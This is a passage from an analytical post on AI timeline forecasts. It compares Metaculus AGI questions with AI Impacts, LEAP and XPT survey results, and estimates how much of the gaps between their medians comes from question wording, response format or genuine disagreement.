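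A footnote in the same post instead describes AGI as a system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists seem more likely to have seen the longer definition. The mismatch shouldn't affect the comparison between the two groups as long as both saw the same text.

The panel also forecast progress on a benchmark from the organization METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. For the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate, the median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among members of the public. But superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. People who nearly agree about the next few months can therefore differ by nine years about later progress. All three groups were probably too cautious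 about 2026, because METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes by the time the survey closed.

### From a conditional date to an ordinary one

The experts' date of 2050 can't be compared directly with a Metaculus median because it assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, which the experts gave only an 80% chance. Their overall probability reaches 50% when their probability conditional on that agreement reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

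| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The 2057 row is our own estimate. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, we take the point halfway between 2050 and 2065, which is the middle of 2057. This assumes the probability rises evenly between those years. If it rises faster at first, as such curves often do, the median is a little earlier.

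We also treat the median answers as if they came from one person, although the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median year. The result depends quite heavily on the 80% probability. At 90%, the median year would be 2053, and at 70% it would be 2063. The post doesn't give the 25% and 75% points for superforecasters, but if their curve has the same shape as the experts', their unconditional median is around 2054.

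The experts' date of 2057 is 25 years later than the Strong AGI median of October 2032, but much of that gap could be due to LEAP's harder definition. Their date is also 15 years later than the 2042 that AI Impacts found for HLMI in December 2024, which is more surprising because LEAP's AGI should arrive earlier than HLMI or at about the same time.

LEAP's experts may be no more sceptical than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. LEAP's definition covers occupations as well as tasks, and the LEAP date falls between the researchers' median for tasks and their median for automating every occupation, which was 2098.

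### Asking what a panel will agree on

A majority of LEAP's own panel decides whether AGI exists. An earlier LEAP question that relied on the panel's later judgement led to a dispute. For that question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the panel's slow scenario describes something close to AGI, which could push answers towards faster progress. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, adds that a predicted share of panelists is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose slow progress should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure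 of that share.

This objection seems right, though how much it matters depends on how obvious the outcome will be. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and thinks everyone would recognize it, expects either nearly the whole panel or almost nobody to choose it. If she answers with the average of those two outcomes, she says 50%, which is also her probability. But if the scenarios are hard to tell apart, the panel will split whatever happens, and the predicted share is weak evidence of how likely each scenario is.

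According to the same comment, the Institute agreed to correct a separate error in how its report described the scenario that best matches reality. The commenter was not completely sure that the point about probabilities was also an error.

The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which has a yes-or-no outcome. Panelists still have to forecast each other's judgement as well as progress in AI. They may expect the panel to take years to accept that a system is good enough in every occupation, which would plausibly push their dates back by a few years but not by several decades.

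### Metaculus-style tests with different forecasters

The closest thing to a test on the Metaculus wording comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Some of them predicted when a single AI system would meet these four criteria:

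- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise
- do well on the interview-level coding problems in APPS
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Three of the XPT question's four criteria closely match Strong AGI criteria, and the fourth comes from the Weak AGI question. Hadshar considers the whole set harder than the Weak AGI criteria. It is probably easier than the Strong AGI criteria, because it has a video game in place of the robot that builds a model car. So if Metaculus forecasters had answered the XPT question, their median would probably have been between their Weak AGI and Strong AGI medians, which were 2028 and 2040 on 31 October 2022, when the tournament's forecasts closed.

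The XPT experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts' median was at least 6 years later than the Metaculus crowd's would probably have been, and the superforecasters' at least 20 years later. Neither the difference in wording nor the date can easily explain these gaps. The format doesn't explain them either, since the XPT asked for years at fixed probabilities, which led to earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

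The XPT forecasters also knew what Metaculus was predicting. At least one team cited its forecasts and suggested that it might be wise to defer to them because of the site's track record. The superforecasters' median forecast was still decades away, so this looks like real disagreement. The disagreement may have shrunk since, because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The groups were small, with at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answering this question.

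Another XPT question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. If the probability rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their date for the four tests. For experts, the same calculation gives about 2056, ten years after their date for the tests.

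Forecasters may have thought that Bostrom would require more than the four tests, or that he would take time to decide. They also gave probabilities for fixed years here, a format that tends to produce later dates. All three could have contributed to the delay, so we can't tell how much of it comes from waiting for a person's judgement.

After the tournament, the Institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070. This time AGI meant that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or that AI had transformed the world to a similar extent. The median was 13% among superforecasters and 25% among experts. Superforecasters had given AI an even chance of passing the four tests by 2060, ten years earlier. Not all the same people answered both questions, and the later one offered no reward for accuracy, but that hardly explains such a large difference. The definition affected these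 forecasts more than the forecaster's group did.

### A Metaculus question close to the HLMI definition

Metaculus also has a question, *Year of machine intelligence outperforming humans*, with nearly the same wording as the survey. It asks when machines will be able to do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers". In a copy of the page from 6 July 2026, the estimate was 11 April 2028.

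Apart from the word "cognitive", this is the core of the HLMI definition, but the date is 14 years earlier than the researchers' 2042. The researchers answered in December 2024 and may have moved their dates earlier since, which would reduce the gap. The word "cognitive" could explain some of the remaining gap, because it excludes physical jobs like wiring a house.

LEAP's AGI question also leaves out physical work, and panelists answered it in spring 2026, so it allows a better comparison. LEAP's definition is easier to meet in two respects, because a system can fail at up to 10% of the tasks in an occupation and cost up to five times as much as a person. Still, the experts' unconditional median is 29 years later than the Metaculus estimate, and even their conditional median is 22 years later. LEAP's looser limits on failed tasks and cost cannot explain why these dates are later.

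This would be very strong evidence of genuine disagreement if we knew that the Metaculus estimate represented the site's forecasters, but that is doubtful. The question came from the community of the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, which probably attracted people who already followed AI closely. The question's page doesn't show how many people answered, and nobody had added any "key factors" to it, which suggests it got little attention.

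The date also fits poorly with the site's main AGI forecasts. It is four months earlier than the Weak AGI median of August 2028, although the Weak AGI question requires only four tests that a typical graduate should find easy. Someone could hold both views by expecting AI to improve extremely fast and a delay before anyone runs the tests. More likely, the people who answered the HLMI-style question are more optimistic than those who answered the Weak AGI question, or took "every" less literally. The estimate shows that some Metaculus users expect something like HLMI very soon, but it can't represent the views of the 1,900 forecasters on the Strong AGI question.

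### What researchers expect from tasks like the Metaculus tests

AI Impacts has never asked its respondents about the Metaculus criteria, but some of the 39 narrower tasks in its 2023 survey come close. One is to assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, using robot hardware not made specially for the job. Grace and colleagues list the tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years to become feasible. None of the tasks in the table below is on that list, so respondents gave each at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033.

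| Metaculus criterion | Closest task in the 2023 survey | Researchers' median |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble a model car | Assemble any LEGO set | 2033 or earlier |
| Explore *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours | Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2033 or earlier |
| Explore *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours | Outperform novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2033 or earlier |
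| Solve APPS coding problems | Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2033 or earlier |
| Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert, with web access | 2033 or earlier |

In the same survey, the forecast for HLMI was 2047, at least 14 years later than for any of these tasks. In December 2024, the Metaculus median for Strong AGI was January 2032. The researchers could therefore agree with Metaculus forecasters about robot assembly, games, coding and exam knowledge, and still give a much later date for HLMI because it covers so much more. This supports the view that a large part of the gap comes from the different definitions.

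The tasks match only approximately. "Any LEGO set" requires a robot to handle thousands of designs, while the Metaculus task involves one model car. But LEGO bricks are made to click together, and a model car may have screws and parts that are harder to fit. Neither Atari task matches the Metaculus criterion exactly, because the task covering all games has no limit on practice, and a system could pass the task covering half of them without playing *Montezuma's Revenge*.

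AI Impacts also kept tasks on the list that AI might already have done. Zhang and colleagues judged that AI had outperformed professional testers at Atari games in 2020, three years before the survey. Researchers who still forecast this as a future achievement either applied a stricter standard or didn't know about the result.

A bigger problem is that the table has no adversarial Turing test, which may be one of the hardest parts of the Strong AGI question. The closest evidence is that 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that, by 2043, some AI systems would be able to "talk like a human expert on most topics". That doesn't show when they expect it to happen. A machine could also talk like an expert and still fail to convince a suspicious judge, over two hours, that it is human.

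Each respondent saw only four of the tasks, so each date comes from a different set of about 250 answers. More importantly, Metaculus requires a single system to meet all of its criteria. Suppose two tasks each have a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033. The chance that both are feasible by then is 25% if the two are independent, and 50% if they always become feasible together. The date for doing all the tasks can't be earlier than the date for the hardest one, and is usually later.

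The survey also asks only when a task becomes feasible, whereas the Metaculus question requires a public announcement. All these differences would push the researchers' date for the Strong AGI question later than the table suggests. They might say 2035 or 2040, but we can't calculate their date from the survey.

Grace and colleagues also tested how the answers had changed since 2022, using only the people who named years for fixed probabilities. The typical wait for HLMI had shortened by about 12 years. The waits for the LEGO task and the two Atari tasks had each changed by less than two years, and all three changes could be due to chance. Researchers can evidently move their HLMI forecasts by more than a decade without much change in their forecasts for the tasks that resemble the Metaculus tests, so an earlier HLMI date doesn't mean that they would also give an earlier date for Strong AGI.

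### How much groups can differ

The widest gap on similar wording comes from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. *High-level machine intelligence*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defined its subject as machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist within ten years. When GovAI combined the answers using the method from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the public's median year was 2026.

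GovAI compared this with the 2061 date that AI researchers gave in 2016, but those researchers had been asked about every task. GovAI doubted that the definitions explained the difference, partly because, it said, an earlier pilot with the 2016 definition had also produced early dates. However, the pilot definition it quotes, about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", differs from the 2016 one and sounds easier to meet.

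A survey from the following year makes a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues gave machine learning researchers a definition close to GovAI's, based on 90% of economically relevant tasks, and the researchers' median was 2060. The public's date was 34 years earlier, though the surveys were only a year apart. The public gave only probabilities for fixed years, a format that usually leads to later dates, so the format doesn't explain why their date was earlier.

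Still, some Americans who said "about 50%" may not have expected such machines within ten years. People often say close to 50% when they have no idea, and a 50% answer for 2028 pulls the median year towards 2028. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median of 50% for 2028, hardly different from the rest. For 2068, their median was 73%, compared with 88% for people without such a degree.

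GovAI also cites a study by Toby Walsh in which non-expert readers of a news article about AI gave a median of 2039 and AI experts gave 2061. But on the METR benchmark in 2026, the public's forecast was seven years later than that of LEAP's experts. So the fact that many Metaculus forecasters are not AI researchers does not necessarily explain their early dates.

Forecasts also differ between groups of researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that expected waits were 49% shorter for people who had studied in Asia than for those who had studied in North America. (If the 49% is a regression coefficient, as their figure for the effect of question format seems to be, the waits were about 39% shorter.) Nobody has explained the difference. Grace and colleagues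 found no significant effect of citation count or time in the field, and say that most of the demographic factors they checked made little difference.

The table lists the gaps between groups that answered the same or nearly the same question.

| Question | Earlier group | Later group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all economically relevant tasks, 2018 and 2019 | US public, 2026 | Machine learning researchers, 2060 | 34 years |
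| XPT's four tests, 2022 | Experts, 2046 | Superforecasters, 2060 | 14 years |
| HLMI, 2023 | Studied in Asia | Studied elsewhere | 11 years |
| LEAP's AGI, 2026 (if before 2100) | Superforecasters, 2047 | Experts, 2050 | 3 years |

Superforecasters gave later dates than experts in 2022 and earlier dates in 2026. The questions and the experts were different, so we can't tell whether superforecasters changed their minds more than experts did. Chance may also have affected the results from the smaller samples. Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents again about three years later. Among the 49 who gave usable answers, the median year moved from 2062 to 2076, a 14-year shift that was not statistically significant. The XPT groups were about as small, so their 14-year gap could also be partly due to chance.

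### Disagreement inside a single group

Forecasts within one group can differ by more than most of these gaps. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years, or from 2030 to 2073. The researchers answered the same question in the same format in the same month, so the 43-year range reflects real disagreement, except where people misread the question or picked a round number.

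About 15% of these researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and about 15% gave 2073 or later. The first group was at least as optimistic as the Metaculus crowd, which gave similar dates for a much easier set of tests.

Researchers' probabilities for a fixed year varied just as widely. In Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, a quarter of researchers gave full automation by 2048 a probability of 1% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Some of this spread comes from combining the questions about tasks and occupations, since people asked about occupations gave lower probabilities.

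LEAP's experts disagree with one another too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions to disagreement between experts, and about half to the uncertainty each expert expressed. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

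Forecasters within each group disagree so much that the group's median depends a good deal on who takes part. If Metaculus attracted only AI researchers, but mainly those who expect HLMI by 2030, its median would be much earlier than the field's. The gap between the two medians would then reflect real disagreement among experts, not between experts and amateurs.

### The experiment that is missing

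To directly measure how much the two groups disagree apart from the effect of wording, someone would have to ask both groups both questions. This would produce four medians, and the table shows which of them we have for December 2024.

| | Strong AGI question | HLMI question |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | 2032 | missing |
| AI Impacts respondents | missing | 2042 |

Suppose, as an invented example, that the researchers gave 2037 for Strong AGI. Their forecast would be five years later than Metaculus's on the same question, and that difference would be real disagreement. The other five years, from 2037 to 2042, would come from the harder definition of HLMI.

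Asking Metaculus forecasters about HLMI would show whether the definition makes as much difference to them as to the researchers. If they said 2034, their median for HLMI would be only two years later than their median for the Metaculus question, compared with a five-year difference for the researchers. The groups would then disagree most about how quickly AI will go from passing a few tests to doing everything. Knowing only one of the missing medians would not reveal this disagreement about AI.

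AI Impacts could ask a random subset of its respondents the Strong AGI question, as it already does with HLMI and FAOL. Metaculus could show the exact HLMI text, including "think feasibility, not adoption", to a random selection of people who have recently forecast Strong AGI. Both groups should answer in the same month, and either use the same format or each be split evenly between formats. They should answer before seeing the crowd's current forecast, to avoid anchoring.

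A few hundred people for each of the four medians should be enough to detect a gap of ten years, though not one of two or three. When Grace and colleagues compared the HLMI answers from 2022 and 2023, the margin of error was about five years in either direction, and we estimate that the smaller group had about 230 people (half of the 461 who answered in 2022).

The main difficulty would be getting people to read the criteria. The Strong AGI question takes several paragraphs to explain, and AI Impacts' whole survey takes about 15 minutes. A researcher who skims the text and answers about "general AI" would give a date closer to the one for HLMI, which would make the groups seem to disagree more than they do. Surveyors could check for this by asking respondents afterwards which criterion they expect an AI system to meet last.

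## Estimating how much of the gap comes from wording

Nobody can directly measure how much Metaculus forecasters and AI researchers disagree until someone runs that experiment, but the published medians allow a rough estimate. The widest gap, between the Weak AGI question and full automation of labor (FAOL), was 90 years in 2023 and 72 in 2024. We estimate that changes in the question alone account for roughly 70% to 90% of it. The gap between the Strong AGI question and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is much smaller, and disagreement could account for anywhere from none to all of it. Other reasonable ways of dividing the gaps give different shares.

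### From Weak AGI to FAOL in four steps

We can order the medians so that each differs from the one before in as few ways as possible. Subtracting neighbouring medians then gives the number of years each change adds.

| Median | 2023 | Years added | 2024 | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 2026 | – | 2026 | – |
| Strong AGI | 2031 | 5 | 2032 | 6 |
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 2040 | 9 | 2037 | 5 |
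| HLMI, both framings combined | 2047 | 7 | 2042 | 5 |
| FAOL, both framings combined | 2116 | 69 | 2098 | 56 |
| Total | | 90 | | 72 |

The October 2023 survey medians come from Grace and colleagues, and the December 2024 medians come from Portfolio, except for 2037, which we estimated earlier from the 2023 framing effect.

We have no Metaculus forecasts from October 2023. The closest in date that we have are from The Decoder, which reported medians of January 2026 for Weak AGI and October 2031 for Strong AGI. Another website reposted The Decoder's article on 18 July 2023, so these medians are at least three months older than the survey answers.

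The December 2024 readings come from the same month as the survey. Two copies of the Weak AGI page from that month, nine days apart, give medians of 11 December 2026 and 14 October 2026. The Strong AGI median was 1 January 2032. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts it at 2031 for the same month, which is practically the same date.

The table gives only whole years, so each step can be off by up to a year. For example, the step from Weak AGI to Strong AGI shrank from nearly six years in 2023 to just over five in 2024, but in the table it appears to grow.

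### What changes at each step

| Step | What changes | Kind of gap | Share in 2023 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI to Strong AGI | The tests | Definitional difference | 6% | 8% |
| Strong AGI to HLMI with fixed probabilities | The event, the people and possibly the format | Mixture that includes genuine disagreement | 10% | 7% |
| Fixed probabilities to both framings | The format | Framing effect | 8% | 7% |
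| HLMI to FAOL | "Every task" becomes "every occupation" | Mostly a framing effect | 77% | 78% |

Only the step from Strong AGI to HLMI switches from Metaculus forecasters to AI Impacts respondents. The two Metaculus questions have the same format and probably many of the same forecasters, though nobody has published the overlap. AI Impacts assigned its questions and framings at random, so the groups behind the three survey medians should hold similar views. The steps that change only the question therefore make up 81 years of the 90-year gap in 2023 (90%) and 67 years of the 72-year gap in 2024 (93%).

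This assumes that drawing a curve on Metaculus works like naming years for fixed probabilities. If it works like giving probabilities for fixed years, the chain should go from Strong AGI to the fixed-years HLMI median, which was 2057 in 2023. The step with the new people is then 26 years (2057 − 2031), and combining the framings moves the median ten years earlier. That leaves 64 of the 90 years (71%) for changes in the question. For 2024, with our estimate of 2050 for the fixed-years median, it leaves 54 of the 72 years (75%).

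The difference between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is so large that the estimate depends more on whether we count it as a wording effect than on how we classify all the other differences. Even if part of it comes from a difference in definition, the definition is part of the question.

### How much of the step to HLMI is disagreement

The ten-year gap between Strong AGI (2032) and HLMI (2042) in December 2024 is harder to divide, because the two forecasts are about different events and come from different people. We would need to know how the researchers would answer the Strong AGI question.

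If the researchers said 2042, as they did for HLMI, the whole ten-year gap would be genuine disagreement. A later date would make sense only if they expected a delay in testing. If they said 2032, like the Metaculus forecasters, none of the gap would be disagreement. They could also give a date before 2032, so zero isn't a strict lower limit.

Their forecasts for narrower tasks suggest a date between these bounds, perhaps 2035 to 2040. Disagreement would then account for three to eight of the ten years, and the harder definition of HLMI would account for the other two to seven.

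These figures apply if Metaculus's format is halfway between the two framings. The table repeats the calculation for the other possibilities, again using the 2023 proportions to convert the researchers' dates.

| If the Metaculus format works like | HLMI median in that format | Gap to Strong AGI | Disagreement | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 2037 | 5 years | 0 to 3 years | 2 to 5 years |
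| A mixture of both | 2042 | 10 years | 3 to 8 years | 2 to 7 years |
| Fixed years | 2050 | 18 years | 8 to 15 years | 3 to 10 years |

In the last row, the like-for-like gap is wider than the published one. If Metaculus forecasters answer as people do when asked for probabilities, the half of the researchers who named years pulled the survey's median towards the Metaculus date, so the framing effect hid some of the disagreement between the groups rather than exaggerating it.

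One argument for attributing more of the gap to disagreement comes from 80,000 Hours, which considers the Strong AGI definition "overly stringent" because it includes general robotic abilities, and robotics lags behind other parts of AI. If forecasters are mainly waiting for robots, they may expect a robot that can build the car at about the same time as robots that can wire houses. The harder definition would then add only a few years, and most of the gap would be disagreement.

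We find this only partly convincing, because a robot that builds one model car, at any cost, could easily arrive many years before robots that do every kind of manual work more cheaply than people.

### The range for each comparison

Comparing either Metaculus question with either survey question also means comparing two groups of people, so the same range of possible disagreement between the groups applies to all four gaps. The table shows this disagreement as a share of each gap in December 2024. The middle estimate is the three to eight years given above, and the outer range is zero to 18 years.

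| Comparison | Gap in 2023 | Gap in 2024 | Disagreement, middle estimate | Disagreement, outer range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI and FAOL | 90 years | 72 years | 4% to 11% | 0% to 25% |
| Strong AGI and FAOL | 85 years | 66 years | 5% to 12% | 0% to 27% |
| Weak AGI and HLMI | 21 years | 16 years | 19% to 50% | None to all |
| Strong AGI and HLMI | 16 years | 10 years | 30% to 80% | None to all |

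Most of the 72-year gap comes from the word "occupation", so it is weak evidence that the crowd and the experts disagree. The ten-year gap is much better evidence, because disagreement could well account for most of it.

The ranges don't include every source of error. We guessed the years 2035 and 2040 because nobody has given an answer, and the ranges would be wider if we had allowed for chance variation in the survey.

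### Why the order of the steps matters

The share of the gap we attribute to each difference also depends on the order in which we change them. Suppose we double both the length and the width of a 10-square-metre garden bed, which makes it 40 square metres. Whichever we double first adds 10 square metres, and the other adds 20. There is no single correct way to divide the extra area between length and width, because each change increases the effect of the other.

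The survey's questions and framings interact in a similar way. In 2023, the typical answers reached a 10% chance within the range the questions covered for both HLMI and FAOL and under both framings, so we can compare all four combinations without fitting a curve. The table uses the medians in AI Impacts' reanalysis.

| Years until a 10% chance | Asked for years | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
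| HLMI | 5 | 10 |
| FAOL | 40 | 50 |

Going from HLMI with years (5) to FAOL with probabilities (50) adds 45 years. If we change the framing first, the framing adds 5 years and the change from tasks to occupations adds 40. If we change tasks to occupations first, that change adds 35 years and the framing adds 10. The framing therefore accounts for 11% of the gap if we change it first and 22% if we change it second, even though the answers are the same.

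One could average the two orders and attribute 7.5 years to the framing. That is a sensible convention, but it adds no information about the researchers. Using ratios doesn't remove the problem either, because asking about occupations multiplies the wait by eight when people name years (40 ÷ 5) and by five when they give probabilities (50 ÷ 10).

The chain from Weak AGI to FAOL first changes the framing, which adds seven years in 2023 (2040 to 2047), and then moves from tasks to occupations, which adds 69. In the reverse order, moving from tasks to occupations would add 53 years (2040 to 2093), and combining the framings would add 23 (2093 to 2116). The 2093 date comes from people asked for years, whose median answer for FAOL was 70 years. This is a rough comparison, because 2093 is a median of individual answers while the other dates come from averaged curves. Both steps change only the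 wording, so the total is 76 years in either order.

The order of the steps matters more for the share of the gap attributed to disagreement. The chain switches from Metaculus forecasters to AI Impacts respondents between Strong AGI and HLMI, then moves to the question about occupations, FAOL. We could instead imagine asking the Metaculus forecasters about HLMI and FAOL before switching to the AI Impacts respondents. Nobody has asked the Metaculus forecasters about FAOL, but an invented example shows what could happen.

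Suppose that in December 2024 the Metaculus forecasters would have given 2037 for HLMI, five years earlier than the researchers. Suppose also that the word "occupation" affects them as it does the researchers, who put FAOL about 4.1 times as far away as HLMI. The forecasters would then put HLMI 13 years away and FAOL 53 years away, in 2077. The groups would be 21 years apart on FAOL (2098 − 2077), compared with five on HLMI, so disagreement would make up 29% of the 72-year gap instead of 7%.

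In an extreme case, the Metaculus forecasters would give the same date for HLMI as for Strong AGI, 2032. The same calculation would then put their FAOL date at 2057, 41 years before the researchers' date, and disagreement would make up 57% of the gap. We think this is unlikely, because the Metaculus tests are so much easier than "every task". Still, the conclusion that most of the 72 years comes from wording depends on the assumption that Metaculus forecasters would give a meaningfully later date for the harder definition.

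### Why years and probabilities give different shares

A gap in median years can also mislead because it depends on how steep each curve is. In the averaged 2023 forecasts, the chance of HLMI rises from 20% to 50% in 16 years (2031 to 2047), or about half a year per percentage point. The same rise takes 59 years for FAOL (2051 to 2110), or about two years per point. A small change in the probability researchers give FAOL can therefore move its median by decades.

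To avoid this, we can compare the probabilities that the groups give for a single year. In a copy of Metaculus's Strong AGI question, probably from late 2024, 75% of the probability falls before the end of April 2042. The copy is about a year newer than the survey answers, but its median of November 2031 is only a month later than the median recorded in July 2023, so it should be close enough for this comparison.

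For the survey, we again assume that probability rises evenly between published points. This gives HLMI about a 41% chance by 2042 (20 + 30 × 11 ÷ 16) and FAOL, with 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051, about 14% (10 + 10 × 5 ÷ 14). The original answers support the HLMI figure, since the median chance within 20 years was 50% in one framing and 30% in the other, an average of 40%.

| Measure | Strong AGI | HLMI | FAOL | Strong AGI to HLMI | HLMI to FAOL |
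|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2031 | 2047 | 2116 | 16 years (19%) | 69 years (81%) |
| Chance by 2042 | 75% | 41% | 14% | 34 points (56%) | 27 points (44%) |
| Chance by 2110 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 15 points (33%) | 30 points (67%) |

The step from Strong AGI to HLMI, the only one that could include disagreement, makes up 19% of the gap in years, but 56% of the gap in probability by 2042 and 33% by 2110. The Metaculus probability of 95% by 2110 is our estimate from the end of the curve, which has 2.3% of the probability after 2199. No year is a neutral choice, so the probabilities don't give a unique share either.

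We can still set an upper limit on how much of the 34-point gap by 2042 comes from disagreement. If the researchers' median for Strong AGI is 2040 or earlier, they must give it at least a 50% chance by 2042. At least nine of the 34 points would then come from the definition (50 − 41), and at most 25 from disagreement (75 − 50). Those 25 points are 41% of the 61-point gap between Strong AGI and FAOL, so wording would still account for most of that gap, though by a much smaller margin than when the gap is measured in years.

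Which question is more sensitive to framing can depend on whether we measure the effect in years or in probability. Asking for a probability instead of a year delays the date with a 10% chance of HLMI by 5 years and the equivalent date for FAOL by 10 years, so FAOL is more sensitive in years. To compare the chances within 40 years, we can fill in the missing answers by again assuming that probability rises evenly. Asking for a probability then lowers the chance of HLMI from about 77% to 50% and the chance of FAOL from 10% to about 7%, so HLMI is more sensitive in probability.

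For most purposes, comparing probabilities for a fairly near year seems better than comparing medians. The researchers' answers cover 2042 directly, while an FAOL median of 2116 lies more than forty years beyond the last date in the fixed-years question. Someone deciding on a pension or a new power station also needs to know how likely advanced AI is within the next few decades, which they can't learn from the distance between two medians. Most people quote the gap in years, however. By that measure, a little over three quarters of the largest gap disappears when the survey asks researchers about tasks instead of occupations.

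### Whether there is a stable belief to measure

All these calculations assume that the researchers have a view about when AI will outperform people, and that wording pushes their answers away from it. But if nearly equivalent questions get answers decades apart, the researchers may have no such view. Most may never have thought about the date, and may put together an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. "Genuine disagreement" might then have no exact size, because there would be no settled belief to compare with the crowd's.

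In a footnote to his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski writes that purists may prefer to say that "expert opinion is undefined or unstable" rather than that experts disagree. Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, though they note that the average of many noisy guesses can still be quite accurate. Averaging only helps when the errors point in different directions, so surveying more people won't correct for a wording that makes nearly everyone give too late a date.

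The survey's answers about human extinction were repeatable but inconsistent. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another random group estimated the chance of this happening because people could not control advanced AI systems. That is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster itself, yet the median was 10%. AI Impacts got the same two medians in 2022, so each wording seems to have its own stable answer.

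We think the objection is right about the exact size of the gap. The same two groups could be five years apart on HLMI and 21 years apart on FAOL, as in the invented example, and neither number would be the true amount of disagreement. We can only say how far apart two groups are for a given question, format and date.

Adamczewski accepts that the answers depend on the wording but thinks they are useful only if combined. He also points out that earlier analyses kept HLMI and FAOL separate but merged the two framings, so anyone who objects to combining answers that depend on wording should have objected to that too. This is a fair reply to people who trust the 2047 date but reject his combined one, though it doesn't show that either date reflects a stable belief.

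If the question wording biases answers by a consistent amount, the survey may still be informative about changes over time and about differences between groups that received the same wording, because the bias would cancel out in those comparisons.

The change between 2022 and 2023 is larger than the framing effect can explain. In 2023, even the researchers asked for probabilities, who gave the later dates, put HLMI only 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Metaculus forecasts also moved earlier. According to The Decoder, the median for Strong AGI went from mid-2057 in about July 2022 to October 2031 a year later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in between. If answers depended only on wording, two groups answering different questions would be unlikely to have moved so far in the same direction over that period.

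The trend is less clear at the early end of the curves. The median forecasts have kept moving earlier since 2016, but the date by which Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI went from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the wait shrank from nine years to four, but seven years had passed, so the date ended up two years later.

A trend in the answers to one question is reliable only if the effect of the question's wording stays about the same. In 2016, researchers expected FAOL to take 2.7 times as long to arrive as HLMI. In 2024 they expected it to take 4.1 times as long, so the effect of the wording has changed for at least one of the questions. The trend is most convincing where different wordings agree on it, as they have since 2022.

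Researchers who studied in Asia and those who studied elsewhere received the same random mix of framings, so the 11-year difference in their HLMI dates can't come from one group having seen an easier question. One group may have been more sensitive to the wording, but that would still be a real difference between them.

It is less certain whether Metaculus forecasters or AI researchers expect AGI later, because the two groups never answered the same question. The HLMI date is later than the Strong AGI date both under every framing in the 2023 survey and in our estimates for 2024, but HLMI's harder definition alone could explain this. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, which is better evidence, experts and superforecasters both gave later dates than the Metaculus crowd probably would have on similar tests.

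The gap has also changed too much for a fixed difference in definitions to explain all of it. In the summer of 2022, the forecasts for Strong AGI (mid-2057) and HLMI (2060) were about three years apart. The gap then grew to 16 years in 2023 and fell to ten in 2024, while the definitions stayed nearly the same. New language models may have brought forward the date for passing the Metaculus tests more than the date for doing "every task", which would widen the part of the gap that comes from definitions. But the Metaculus crowd also seems to have reacted more strongly to the same news.

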